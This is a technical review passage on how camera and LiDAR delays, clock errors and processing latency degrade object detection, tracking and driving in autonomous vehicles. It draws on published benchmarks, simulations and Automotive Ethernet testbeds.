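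The length of a frame depends on the dataset. In KITTI, the LiDAR runs at about 10 Hz, so one frame is about 100 ms and five are about 500 ms. In nuScenes, one frame could be 50 ms, 83 ms or 500 ms, depending on whether it refers to the LiDAR (20 Hz), the cameras (12 Hz) or the labels (2 Hz).

The most likely value is 500 ms. Shahriar and colleagues count camera and LiDAR delays in the same unit, which makes sense only if both sensors' frames are equally long, as they are when a frame is the interval between labeled moments. The size of the loss also fits a 500 ms delay. *AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) gives its nuScenes delays in seconds. With the LiDAR 250 ms late, the detector CMT lost 49% of its mAP and UniBEV lost 48%. With it 500 ms late, they lost 65% and 64%. These figures cover all object classes, so they support the 500 ms reading but don't prove it.

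If that reading is right, MVXNet lost more from a 100 ms lag than BEVFusion did from a 500 ms lag. The datasets differ in their traffic and in their rules for matching boxes to objects, so this comparison doesn't show that BEVFusion is the more robust design.

Results for a delay of "one frame" are also of little use for judging a car whose camera runs at 30 Hz, because one frame then lasts only 33 ms. Few of these tests cover delays that short, because researchers can only substitute measurements that exist in the recording. Wang and colleagues tested a 50 ms LiDAR delay using the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. Even this short delay lowered CMT's score from 72.9 to less than 70.0.

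### Why late LiDAR data hurts detection most

LiDAR measures distance directly, while a camera image mainly shows direction and appearance. A typical fusion detector therefore places its boxes where the LiDAR points are and uses the image to help identify the objects. If the image is old, the detector may attach the wrong appearance to some points, but the points are still in the right place. If the LiDAR scan is old, the boxes move to where the objects used to be. When Shahriar and colleagues delayed MVXNet's LiDAR input by five frames, its boxes shifted towards the objects' past positions and it missed some objects.

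Yu and colleagues showed how heavily fusion detectors depend on LiDAR by removing data instead of delaying it. When they removed every LiDAR point, all three fusion detectors they tested scored zero, although the cameras still worked. When they instead removed every nuScenes camera except the front one, TransFusion's mAP fell only from 66.9 to 64.4. Because TransFusion gains so little from images, late images should have little effect on its accuracy.

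Wang and colleagues show in their experiments how much of the loss comes from simple displacement. They scored static and moving objects separately, divided at 0.2 m/s, and repeated the test after correcting the old LiDAR data for the car's own movement. The table shows CMT's mAP.

| Objects | LiDAR on time | 250 ms late | 500 ms late | 250 ms late, corrected | 500 ms late, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
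| All | 70.3 | 35.9 | 24.8 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
| Static | 61.0 | 32.2 | 22.8 | 59.8 | 58.6 |
| Moving | 36.8 | 16.4 | 9.0 | 21.1 | 11.9 |

Both groups score lower than all objects together, probably because a detection with a wrong speed estimate can end up in the wrong group.

The correction recovers almost all of the loss for static objects. It hardly helps for moving objects at 500 ms because it does not account for their own motion. Overall, it recovers about 64% of the loss at 500 ms, compared with 65% for UniBEV.

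Many of the largest reported losses come from tests that apply no such correction. In the left-turn and residential scenes of Finkenzeller and colleagues, for example, the other cars were parked, yet CLOCs missed nearly all of them when the LiDAR was 200 ms late. A car that measures its own motion and knows how old the scan is could avoid much of that loss. Both Wang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues have trained models to tolerate delay, which a later section covers.

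### Scoring old boxes against current positions

Wang and colleagues' correction moves the old scan to the time of the image, which is also the time of the labels. This removes both misalignment and staleness, so the correction cannot show which of them caused the loss. Calculating how a perfect detector would score if its output were old but otherwise correct helps to separate the two.

The 4.09 m car from the first section can be displaced by up to 1.36 m before its IoU falls below 0.5. If the data is 200 ms old, a relative speed of 6.8 m/s, or about 25 km/h, produces that displacement. The recording cars in three of the four scenes from Finkenzeller and colleagues drove faster than that, and the fourth drove at up to 30 km/h. Even a detector that drew a perfect box around every car in the old scan would therefore be scored as missing most parked and oncoming cars.

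Cars ahead in the same lane are the exception, because they keep their distance and so stay in nearly the same relative position however old the scan is. This probably explains why CLOCs, EPNet and Frustum ConvNet all still found 20% to 23% of the cars in the urban scene with the LiDAR 200 ms late, and 18% to 23% at 800 ms. The urban scene is the only one in which the car carrying the sensors follows other traffic.

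The calculation gives a similar speed limit for MVXNet. KITTI normally requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars, which allows a displacement of 0.72 m. Over 100 ms, that displacement corresponds to 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. Staleness alone could therefore account for most of the 88% loss.

This explanation fits some classes better than others. A pedestrian's box is much smaller than a car's and tolerates less displacement, yet pedestrian scores fell less than car scores. The recording car may have been moving slowly or stopped in many of the places where it encountered pedestrians, but the published scores do not include its speed.

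A further test by Shahriar and colleagues supports the explanation. They delayed both of BEVFusion's sensors by one frame, so the image and scan matched again. The score for cars fell to 9.6, from 30.5 when only the LiDAR was late, whereas it should have recovered if misalignment had caused the loss. This makes sense if the labels described the current moment, because BEVFusion had no current data with both sensors late but could still use the current image to help place some cars when only the LiDAR was late.

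MVXNet's results support the same conclusion. Pairing an old image with a current scan barely lowered its score, while using an old scan removed most of the score whether or not the image was also old. The misalignment is 100 ms whether the image or the scan is one frame late, so misalignment alone cannot explain the difference, but the age of the scan can.

Kuhse and colleagues show that the measured error depends strongly on which moment the output should describe. If every sensor is 200 ms late, the error is zero when the output should describe the moment the sensors actually took their measurements. When it should describe the moment they were supposed to take them, the estimated average position error is 0.34 m and the F1 score falls from 1 to 0.78. In a simulated drive with a growing shared delay, the correlation between anchored misalignment and position error was 0.81 with the intended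 times as the reference, but 0.09 with the actual time of the first image.

Detections can reasonably be scored against objects' current positions or their positions when the LiDAR scan was captured. A planner needs current positions, so the first score describes the danger if nothing corrects for the delay. The second shows what the car could recover with a known delay and perfect prediction, and it is more useful when the delay is constant and known. If a clock error hides the delay, the planner does not predict far enough ahead, and the first score is closer to how the car would perform.

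Tests with a late camera and a current LiDAR scan largely avoid this problem because the data that determines an object's position is up to date, so they measure the effect of misalignment more cleanly. Based on the averages above, with a camera delay of 200 ms, VirConv-L lost 5% of its recall, EPNet 7%, Frustum ConvNet 86% and CLOCs 90%.

### Why equal delays spare tracking

Shahriar and colleagues also tested MMF-JDT, a model that detects and tracks cars at the same time, on KITTI. A camera delay of three frames (about 300 ms) cut its MOTA by 73%, and identity switches rose as the delay grew. They suggest that tracking depends more on the camera because image details help the model recognize the same car from one frame to the next, while sparse LiDAR points look much alike.

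Delaying both sensors by five frames lowered MOTA by only 1.4%. BEVFusion, by contrast, lost 89% of its score for cars when both sensors were one frame late. Tracking has an advantage when everything is late by the same amount, because the measurements still arrive in order and at even intervals, so the tracker can link the boxes as usual.

That explanation is incomplete, because MOTA also depends on where the boxes are. With data 500 ms old, a car's box would fall below an IoU of 0.5 at any relative speed above 2.7 m/s (about 10 km/h). If the researchers had compared the tracks with current positions, a loss of 1.4% would be possible only if almost nothing in the scenes moved relative to the autonomous vehicle.

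The likely explanation for the tracker's behavior is that Shahriar and colleagues scored the detectors against current labels but the tracker against labels from the time of the delayed data. The small remaining loss could come from the start of each recording, where there are no earlier frames to substitute. Shahriar and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that tracking does not need precise three-dimensional boxes. A looser matching rule would help with distant cars and cars ahead in the same lane, but hardly with parked cars that the vehicle passes within half a second. Scoring every output against both sets of labels would show which explanation is right.

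Random delays of up to five frames cut multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA) by 60.5%. Suppose a car moves forward at 10 m/s relative to the sensors, which take a measurement every 100 ms, and three successive measurements reach the tracker with ages of 0, 500 and 100 ms. The measurements place the car at 0 m, −4 m and then +1 m. The car appears to jump back 4 m and then forward 5 m, although it moved forward 1 m each time. A tracker designed for smooth motion may treat these as different cars.

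The camera and LiDAR also had different delays in this test, so their measurements were misaligned with each other as well as out of order. The 60.5% therefore combines both effects. The tracker did not have true timestamps, which would have let software put the measurements back in order and calculate the correct speeds.

### Whether early fusion is more robust

Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that early fusion is probably the most resistant to delay, because the model has access to all the raw data and can use one sensor to make up for the other. VirConv-L lost only 9% of its recall when the LiDAR was 200 ms late, while the other three models lost 84% to 91%. However, Shahriar and colleagues describe MVXNet as early fusion too, and it lost 88% of its score for cars with a delay of only 100 ms.

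Much of this disagreement comes from differing definitions of early fusion. Yu and colleagues define it as adding image features to the original LiDAR points, and they place both MVXNet and EPNet in that group. Finkenzeller and colleagues call EPNet deep fusion. By their definitions, MVXNet is also closer to deep fusion, because it combines LiDAR data with features extracted from the image rather than with the raw image.

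MVXNet and EPNet also both withstand a late image fairly well but collapse when the LiDAR is late. When the models are grouped by how they work, the two studies agree about this kind of model, with VirConv-L as the only exception.

VirConv-L's result is hard to explain by early fusion alone. On the highway, the oncoming cars in a 200 ms old scan were about 11 m from their current positions, yet VirConv-L still found 66% of them, so it must have had another source for their current distances. That source may be its "virtual" points, which are extra three-dimensional points estimated from the camera image, usually with the help of a LiDAR scan to get the distances right. If the test used virtual points created from the original, synchronized data, VirConv-L would have had current LiDAR distances even when the LiDAR scan was late.

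On the highway, VirConv-L's precision fell from 0.91 to 0.56 with late LiDAR but was 0.92 with a late camera. This fits the idea that the model had both old and current distances, because reporting some cars twice, once at each position, would produce this pattern. Repeating the test with virtual points made from the delayed scan would show how much of the robustness comes from the model's design.

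The evidence for the other designs is also limited, because Finkenzeller and colleagues tested only one model of each kind. Even a single model's results can vary between datasets. Late images hardly affected MVXNet on KITTI, but in tests by Yu and colleagues, it lost 21% of its mAP on nuScenes and 3% on Waymo when half the camera frames were stuck.

The scoring method greatly affects how well late fusion appears to tolerate timing errors. On KITTI, CLOCs lost about 90% of its recall at 200 ms, while the Autoware-based late fusion from the previous section still had an average F1 score of 0.70 with timing errors of up to 600 ms. But Kuhse and colleagues scored the Autoware-based software against its own correctly timed output and counted some boxes as the same object even when they were more than 7 m apart, whereas CLOCs' boxes had to overlap the true ones by half.

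Yu and colleagues list robustness to the failure of one sensor as an advantage of late fusion, since each sensor has its own detector. That advantage may hold when a sensor delivers nothing, because the software can rely on the other. A late sensor is harder to handle, because it still delivers plausible objects in the wrong places. If the software keeps only objects that both sensors confirm, as the Autoware-based software does, one late sensor can make it discard cars that the other detected correctly.

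## What happens when the whole perception result arrives late

Even when camera and LiDAR data match perfectly, the planner can get an outdated picture, because the road changes while the data is transferred and processed. Ordinary detection scores don't measure this delay, because they compare each output with the image it came from, however long the detector took.

### Streaming accuracy

*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) introduced streaming accuracy, which compares the latest output available at each moment with the world at that moment. For each image, arriving at time *t*ᵢ, the benchmark takes the last output the detector delivered before *t*ᵢ and scores it against the true objects at *t*ᵢ. If nothing new is ready, it scores the previous output again. The method works with any score for single images, such as average precision, which becomes streaming average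 precision.

The following example shows how a slower, more accurate detector can score lower than a faster one. A self-driving car is waiting at a junction, with a camera that takes an image every 50 ms. Of every 100 cars in view, 60 are standing still and 40 are crossing at 10 m/s. As in earlier examples, a box counts as correct if it is at most 1.36 m out of place. Both detectors draw perfect boxes around the cars they find.

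| | Fast detector | Slow detector |
|---|---|---|
| Processing time | 40 ms | 190 ms |
| Cars found, scored against the original image | 80 | 95 |
| Age of the output when scored | 50 ms | 200 to 350 ms |
| Movement of a crossing car in that time | 0.5 m | 2 to 3.5 m |
| Cars found, streaming | 80 | 57 |

The slow detector correctly locates only 57 cars, which is 95% of the 60 stationary ones. Its 38 boxes for crossing cars are in the wrong place and count as false positives, which lowers its precision to 60%. If every car were stationary, it would still outperform the faster detector, with 95 correct detections to 80.

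Each output from the slow detector stays in use until the next one is ready, so its age can reach nearly twice the detector's processing time.

### Waiting and forecasting

Li and colleagues tested detectors on 24 city-driving videos at 30 frames per second, using a single graphics processor. The table shows average precision out of 100.

| Detector | Scoring | Time per image (ms) | Average precision |
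|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ordinary | 700.5 | 38.0 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | streaming | 700.5 | 6.2 |
| RetinaNet, one-fifth resolution | streaming | 31.2 | 6.0 |
| Mask R-CNN, half resolution | streaming | 56.7 | 12.0 |
| The same, with waiting | streaming | 56.7 | 13.0 |
| The same, with waiting and forecasting | streaming | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Mask R-CNN, three-quarter resolution, with waiting and forecasting | streaming | 92.7 | 17.8 |

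Hybrid Task Cascade was highly accurate, but 21 new images arrived while it processed one. RetinaNet kept up with the camera only by using images so small that it found almost no small or medium-sized objects. The best detector was between these extremes and took longer than the 33.3 ms between images.

A detector can produce fresher results by waiting for the next image before it starts. Mask R-CNN at half resolution takes 1.7 image intervals, so when it finishes, the newest image is already 0.7 intervals old and the next is due in 0.3. If the detector always starts immediately on the newest image, its output is about 100 ms old on average when scored. If it waits for the next image, the average falls to 83 ms, even though the processor is idle 15% of the time. Li and colleagues propose waiting if the next run, started immediately, would finish closer to the latest image's arrival than the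 last run did, counting only images that have arrived by the time each run finishes.

Forecasting helped more. A Kalman filter, which estimates an object's position and speed from a series of imperfect measurements, moved each box to where the object should be at the time of scoring. This took less than 2 ms on an ordinary processor. With part of the delay compensated, a slower, more accurate version of the detector now scored highest. In a simulation with unlimited graphics processors, the score rose only to 20.3, since each image still took time to process.

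These results reflect the detectors and hardware of 2020. Two years later, some detectors could finish each image before the next one arrived, so their outputs were always one frame late. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception*, trained such a detector to predict the boxes for the next image from the last two. That alone raised its streaming average precision from 31.2 to 34.2, and the full method gained 4.9 points, partly by giving fast-moving objects more weight in training.

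A detector that always predicts one frame ahead suits a constant delay. For varying delays, *4DSegStreamer* (2025) describes several later designs that adjust how far ahead they predict based on the processing time. *Bend the Clock* (2026) applies forecasting to event cameras, which report brightness changes at individual pixels instead of taking whole images. Its detector predicts where objects will be when its output becomes available.

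### 3D detection under varying delay

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how 3D detection from six cameras degrades on slower computers in *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*. They used nuScenes recordings labelled 12 times a second and ran the detectors on two desktop graphics cards and the Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer. Their detector, LASP, predicts a path along with each bounding box. When the planner needs the box, the software moves it along the path to account for the time that has passed.

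The table shows streaming mAP out of 100, with the time per frame in brackets.

| Detector | RTX 3090 | GTX 1060 | Jetson AGX Orin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 31.0 (417 ms) | 7.4 (3.3 s) | not tested |
| BEVDepth | 32.3 (116 ms) | 22.6 (714 ms) | not tested |
| StreamPETR | 39.1 (38 ms) | 36.8 (156 ms) | 29.9 (476 ms) |
| LASP | 40.3 (41 ms) | 39.8 (169 ms) | 35.3 (556 ms) |

StreamPETR's score fell by 6% when its processing time rose from 38 to 156 ms, and by 24% when it rose to 476 ms. The model was retrained for each computer's frame rate, so the score could fall further if a model trained at one rate were run on a slower computer.

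The 24% loss is close to the 23% that the detector CMT lost in the *AsyncBEV* tests when LiDAR data was 500 ms late but corrected for the car's own movement. The losses are probably similar because nuScenes scores boxes in map coordinates, so the box around a parked car stays in the right place however late it arrives. The remaining loss comes mostly from the movement of other road users.

Peng and colleagues also compared ways of handling the delay on the Jetson. Leaving each box in place until the next result gave an mAP of 30.4. Training the detector to predict one fixed future moment gave 31.4, and moving each box at constant speed gave 33.1. The constant-speed correction improved mAP almost as much as software acceleration, which raised the frame rate to 3.4 frames per second and gave 33.4. LASP reached 35.3 without acceleration.

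Part of LASP's gain came from handling uneven intervals between past images. Many detectors are designed to combine information from several evenly spaced earlier frames. Without adjustment for the actual intervals, LASP's score fell to 32.7.

All these corrections depend on accurate timestamps. If a clock error makes the measured delay shorter than the real one, the correction will be too small, no matter how good the forecasting model is.

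### The distance that 100 ms costs

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of mathematical driving rules that the company Mobileye published in 2017, gives a formula for the smallest safe gap to a vehicle ahead:

*d* = *v*₁ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*₁ + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*B*).

*v*₁ is the speed of the following car, *v*₂ the speed of the vehicle ahead and ρ the following car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes at its maximum rate *B*. The following car accelerates at up to *a* until it responds, then brakes at no less than *b*. The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before responding, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

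With *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s², *B* = 8 m/s² and both vehicles at the same speed, increasing the response time from 0.5 to 0.6 s lengthens the safe gap by 2.2 m at 50 km/h, to 25.1 m. At 120 km/h, the gap grows by 5.2 m, to 100.0 m. At constant speed, a car would travel only 1.4 m and 3.3 m in the extra 100 ms. The gap grows by more than that because the following car may accelerate during this time and then need more room to brake.

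If the car keeps a gap that allows for a 0.5 s response but takes 0.6 s to respond, it hits the stopped vehicle ahead at about 15 km/h in the city case and 23 km/h in the motorway case, unless it brakes harder than 4 m/s².

The response time runs from the event on the road until the car brakes, so it includes the wait for the next measurement and the delay in the brakes. It also has to cover slow perception results. On the vehicle that He and Shi measured, one result in a hundred took at least 240 ms longer than the average. Allowing for an extra 240 ms adds 5.4 m to the gap at 50 km/h. The car has to keep this extra distance all the time, even though it rarely needs it.

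### Driving with late decisions in simulation

A recording cannot show whether a late result causes a crash, because the recorded car drives the same way whatever the detector reports. In a closed-loop simulation, the software's decisions move the car, which changes what its sensors detect next. But many such simulations pause while the software computes, which makes a slow system look as good as a fast one. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a method that times each computation and then advances CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, by the same amount of time.

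*SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same planner with several delays on 220 CARLA routes. The planner turns camera images directly into a path, so the delay applies to the whole decision rather than to a separate list of objects. Commands took effect only after the added delay, while the traffic kept moving. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for violations, and the success rate is the share of routes completed in time without a violation. Both are averages over three runs.

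| Added delay (ms) | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.3 | 56.4% |
| 100 | 75.6 | 52.1% |
| 500 | 50.2 | 16.7% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 0.9% |

The planner also made decisions less often as the delay grew, so the results combine the effects of late and infrequent decisions.

Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, varied only how often the car received a new command. On 32 short CARLA routes, the same model completed 82.1% of the route distance with a new command every 100 ms and 94.0% with one every 50 ms. Red-light violations fell from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometer. The overall driving score hardly changed because other violations offset the gain. The 100 ms result comes from a single run, and the model drove poorly at both command intervals, as the high violation rates show.

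In *DriveWLA* (2026), letting the simulator run during computation instead of pausing it reduced the overall score from 41.5 to 29.4 across 436 scenarios. The average delay was 1.73 s, including the time to generate the simulated images. Route completion fell, but the measures for avoiding collisions and near-collisions improved. The car may have met fewer hazards because it covered less of each route, so a low collision count alone is weak evidence that a slow system is safe.

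Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, studied a much longer delay by using a manipulated camera image to raise a detector's processing time from about 0.1 to 3.2 s. The simulated car, which had no collisions without the attack, crashed in all 40 car-following runs with it and also ran a red light.

To compensate for the delay, the car's controller predicted the other vehicle's movement by assuming constant speed. But Chen and colleagues note that such controllers usually predict only about 2 s ahead, which is shorter than the delay. The attack also made some detections wrong, so the crashes cannot be attributed to delay alone.

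### Old scans with current timestamps

Shahriar and colleagues used Autoware to study a case in which the software cannot detect that its data are old. In a simulated district of Tokyo, they mixed earlier LiDAR scans with the genuine ones and gave the old scans current timestamps. At a junction, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In a second scenario, the car braked hard for a vehicle that had already gone, which could cause a rear-end collision.

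An old scan can lack a vehicle that has since arrived and still contain one that has since left, so the same fault can cause both missed and false detections. Forecasting would not have helped, because the timestamps showed no delay to correct. Mixing old and new scans could also make the tracker treat one vehicle's old and new positions as two vehicles. It also caused errors in the car's estimate of its own position, which could make it leave its lane or hit a curb.

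The two scenarios show that a timing fault can lead to a crash in a complete driving system. Shahriar and colleagues illustrate single cases and don't give a number of runs, so the scenarios can't be used to estimate how often a crash would happen. They also did not repeat the attack on a real car.

### A real car that keeps moving

*DrivingBench* (2026) reports a rare measurement of delay in a real car, a Toyota Corolla that general-purpose vision-language models drove by issuing motion commands. The car kept moving while a model computed its next command. With the model Astra, the car typically travelled about 4 m between the last image the model received and the acceptance of its command. The median time between a model's previous action and its next motion command ranged from 4.9 s for Astra to 22.2 s for the slowest model.

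Stopping the car during computation avoids stale images but has its own cost. The Corolla's power steering turned the wheels only once the car was rolling, so a steering change took a median of 4.0 s from standstill and 1.9 s on the move. These models are far slower than the perception software in a self-driving car, and the test does not isolate the effect of delay on safety. (The next section covers tests that drop frames on embedded hardware.)

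### Gradual decline or a sharp threshold

Maghsoumi and Fallah expect racing cars to fail abruptly once the delay passes a threshold. Their claim is conceptual and not yet supported by measurements, but control theory does predict such a threshold.

Suppose a car corrects its sideways position error *y* at a rate proportional to the error it measured τ seconds ago:

d*y*/d*t* = −*k* × *y*(*t* − τ).

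If *k* × τ is below 0.37, the error shrinks smoothly. Between 0.37 and 1.57 (π/2), the car swings from side to side, but the swings shrink. Above 1.57, they grow. With *k* = 2 per second, swinging begins at a delay of 184 ms and the car becomes unstable at 785 ms. With a more aggressive correction of *k* = 5 per second, it becomes unstable at 314 ms. These limits do not apply directly to a real car, which has more complicated dynamics and can predict its own movement.

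The measured averages decline more gradually. StreamPETR's detection score fell by 6% and then 24% as its processing time rose. In the *SWIFT* test, the driving score fell by 4.7 points over the first 100 ms of delay, by about 6.3 points per 100 ms between 100 and 500 ms, and by about 7.8 points per 100 ms after that. But the success rate dropped from 52% to 17% between 100 and 500 ms, and *SWIFT* tested no delays in between, so a sharp threshold could lie there. Chen and colleagues compared only about 0.1 s with 3.2 s, so their attack provides even less evidence about a threshold.

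Average performance over many routes can also decline gradually when each encounter has a sharp threshold. In the motorway example above, the car stops in time with a response time of 0.5 s and crashes with 0.6 s. A longer gap would raise that threshold, so a test that mixes many gaps and speeds would show crashes becoming steadily more common as the delay grows. To find the thresholds, researchers would have to repeat the same encounter while increasing the delay in small steps.

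## What hardware-in-the-loop testbeds for Automotive Ethernet reveal

In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose the delay and applied it to a recording or a simulation. Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) tests run real computers or network devices on simulated or replayed inputs, so delays can also arise on their own in switches, clocks and processors. Each testbed below uses real hardware for only part of the car, and none traces the effects of a network timing fault all the way to a crash.

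### The parts of a testbed

A complete HIL testbed for Automotive Ethernet would have six parts:

- Sensor nodes, which are either real sensors or small computers that replay a recording.
- A switch, where messages from different sensors compete for the same link.
- A time source, usually a gPTP grandmaster.
- A fusion computer, which runs the software under test.
- A fault injector, which delays, drops, repeats or wrongly timestamps messages.
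- An independent measuring clock, which records when each message really passes a point on the cable.

Replaying recorded data makes a test repeatable but removes the sensor from it. The testbed has to use the moment of replay as the capture time, so the test omits the delays from exposure, the LiDAR sweep and processing inside the sensor. It therefore cannot show whether a sensor timestamps its data too late.

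The testbed needs a measuring clock that isn't synchronized to the grandmaster. If the grandmaster's time jumps by 50 ms, the clocks synchronized to it jump too, and latencies calculated from their timestamps can still look normal.

### Timing effects that appear only on real hardware

In *From Code to Road*, Wu, Kirchner and colleagues (2026) move driving software through three stages and list the timing effects each one adds. In the first, the software and the simulated road share one computer. In the second, the software runs on its own computer and exchanges data with the simulator over Ethernet, which adds communication delays and differences in how fast the two machines execute the same code. The third stage connects a real vehicle, which adds delays in its internal network, middleware, brakes and steering. They do not measure how much each effect contributes.

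Virtual tests can easily miss clock errors. *Characterization of latency and jitter in TSN emulation* (Gracia, Briz and colleagues, 2025) describes a TSN network built from virtual devices inside one Linux computer. The devices run real network software, but they all read the same clock, so the offset between them is always zero. A simulation can include only the clock drift that someone programs into it.

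Tests on real hardware also reveal faults that simulations are unlikely to include. Some network cards can send a frame at a scheduled time, which a computer needs to follow a TSN schedule precisely. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Scheduled Transmission and Hardware Timestamping*, Hirofuchi (2026) tested this function on the Intel E830, a data-center card, and found that the standard drivers could make it send frames at the wrong time.

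The card keeps only a short time value that restarts every 67.1 ms, so the driver has to convert the full time into a position within that period. The driver discards the whole seconds before taking the remainder, which generally gives the wrong result because one second is not a whole number of 67.1 ms periods. The card also sends a frame immediately if its scheduled time is more than about 33.6 ms ahead. A simulated card that followed its schedule would show neither problem.

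### A disturbed clock on four Raspberry Pis

Shahriar and colleagues built their testbed from four Raspberry Pi computers with TSN boards, connected by an Automotive Ethernet switch. One computer replayed KITTI camera images and another replayed KITTI LiDAR scans, both at about 10 Hz. A third ran the ROS 2 synchronizer with a pairing tolerance of 0.10 s. The fourth took part in the network but handled no sensor data.

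For the first five seconds, the true capture times of paired images and scans stayed within 0.10 s of each other. The researchers then disturbed the shared clock for five seconds. The true misalignment and the age of the data both spiked, but the software kept accepting pairs because their timestamps still looked close. The test reproduced the failure predicted by the earlier example of a fast LiDAR clock, using real clocks and real pairing software.

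The 100 ms tolerance gave little protection. When both sensors deliver 10 measurements a second, the closest scan is always within 50 ms of an image, so the tolerance rejects nothing unless data are missing. The test does not show how many of the bad pairs a tighter limit, such as 20 ms, would have rejected.

The testbed also does not measure how much those pairs reduce accuracy. Shahriar and colleagues measured the losses separately, on stored datasets, with whole-frame delays they chose. The clock disturbance produced short bursts of misalignment, which could do less harm than a steady delay, or more harm to a tracker that depends on regular data. Running the detector on the pairs the testbed produced would settle this.

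Both sensor streams also stopped for about 0.2 s at a time during the disturbance, because ROS 2 did not publish messages with timestamps earlier than the last one. A simple timeout might have detected these gaps, depending on its limit. At 10 Hz, messages normally arrive 100 ms apart, so a limit of 150 ms would catch a 0.2 s gap, but a limit of 350 ms, chosen to tolerate two lost messages in a row, would miss it.

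The timeout would also need to run on a local clock that nothing resets. The fusion computer followed the same disturbed time as the sensors, so a timer that read the shared time could have measured a gap much shorter than the real one. Even with a local clock, the alarm would only indicate that data were missing, not why, because a single lost image leaves a similar gap. A steady clock offset leaves no gap, so the timeout would miss it. Shahriar and colleagues suggest monitoring the jitter and freshness of messages, but the detector they tested works differently and is covered in a later section.

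They also note that they have not repeated the test on a vehicle and that the testbed lacks the varying network delays of a real car. The result shows that the pairing software can fail in this way, but not how often an ordinary clock fault would cause the failure.

### Lost camera images on an embedded computer

Two related studies run the driving software on real hardware but use a simple network. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ADDT*, connected a workstation running the CARLA simulator to an NVIDIA Jetson Xavier, a small computer used in robots and vehicles. The simulator sends camera images at 10 Hz, and the Jetson returns commands that drive the simulated car.

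In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) used the same arrangement but had a language model write the test scenarios. They tested modular driving software, which has separate programs for perception, planning and control, and end-to-end software, which uses a single neural network to turn front-camera images into steering commands.

The testbed creates timing faults by delaying the timestamps of some images. If the delay is longer than the perception model can tolerate, the image counts as lost. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the car completed its task at different rates of image loss.

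| Software | Maneuver | Study | 1% lost | 2% lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | Overtaking | ADDT | 97.08 | 87.50 | 73.75 | 54.58 |
| | | FaultGene | 94.83 | 85.25 | 71.69 | 62.33 |
| | Sharp turn | ADDT | 100.00 | 99.58 | 96.25 | 88.75 |
| | | FaultGene | 99.58 | 98.60 | 94.83 | 86.18 |
| | Following a vehicle | ADDT | 99.58 | 99.58 | 97.92 | 94.16 |
| | | FaultGene | 97.92 | 96.05 | 95.91 | 92.37 |
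| End-to-end | Sharp turn | ADDT | 98.39 | 98.39 | 92.58 | 84.60 |
| | | FaultGene | 99.17 | 98.12 | 91.86 | 82.56 |
| | Lane following | ADDT | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.16 | 90.33 |
| | | FaultGene | 100.00 | 99.37 | 95.27 | 88.45 |

The same loss of images nearly halves the success rate in overtaking but lowers it by only about five percentage points when the car follows another vehicle. Yuan and Kurdahi attribute this to overtaking's greater dependence on a consistent flow of sensor data. Missing images also matter less in following because the relative position of the vehicle ahead hardly changes between images, whereas positions change quickly during overtaking.

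ADDT's percentages for the modular software are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests that each comes from 240 runs. With that many runs, chance could move the 54.58% figure by about six points either way, but it could not explain the difference between overtaking and following.

The results may also indicate how lost images cause failures. If each lost image had the same independent chance of ruining a run, doubling the loss rate would square the success rate. For overtaking, success was 73.75% at 5% loss, so this rule predicts 54.4% at 10%, almost exactly what ADDT measured. The rule fits badly between 1% and 2% loss, however, where it predicts 94.2% and ADDT measured 87.50%. In the sharp turn, success at 10% loss was 88.75%, below the predicted 92.6%. That could happen if a run usually survives one lost image in the turn but not several in a row. If losses are independent, two in a row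 occur about every 17 minutes at 1% loss and every 10 seconds at 10%.

FaultGene's results rank the maneuvers in the same order, but they are a weak replication because the two studies share a platform and some researchers. Yuan and Kurdahi also trained the scenario generator with ADDT runs as the reference. They wanted to reproduce ADDT's pattern with less manual work.

Both studies connect the simulator to the driving computer by ordinary Ethernet, and the injector decides which images go missing. They therefore measure how well the car copes with lost images, but not how many images a car's network would lose. The share of images lost can differ greatly from the share of Ethernet frames lost, because one image fills many Ethernet frames (1,536 in the earlier example). If the network lost one Ethernet frame in 10,000 at random and did not resend it, about 14% of those images would arrive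 incomplete. A switch that runs out of memory would instead lose many Ethernet frames together, which could destroy fewer images but several in a row.

Run time limits how finely such a testbed can search for a dangerous delay. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate 12 minutes per run, including setup. At that rate, testing 50 delays for a single maneuver, with 240 runs each, would take 100 days on one testbed.

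### Testbeds that measure the network itself

An early testbed compared ordinary Ethernet with Audio Video Bridging (AVB), the standards from which TSN developed. In *Performance Evaluation of an Open-Source Audio-Video Bridging/Time-Sensitive Networking Testbed*, Xu, Adamsky and colleagues connected two small computers by a 100 Mb/s link and sent a video file from one to the other alongside increasing amounts of background traffic. The latency limit for the most urgent class of traffic was 2 ms.

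With AVB, every message met the limit at every load. With ordinary Ethernet, 0.06% of the measured delays exceeded it at 80% of the maximum background load, and 8.1% at full load. The average jitter differed much less, reaching 0.13 ms with AVB and 0.18 ms without. AVB thus mainly helped the slowest messages, which have little effect on the average.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the ordinary Ethernet messages came from a script in Python, a relatively slow programming language, so the script may have caused part of the delay. Second, the testbed had no switch, so messages competed for the link only inside the sending computer. Xu and colleagues planned to add switches later.

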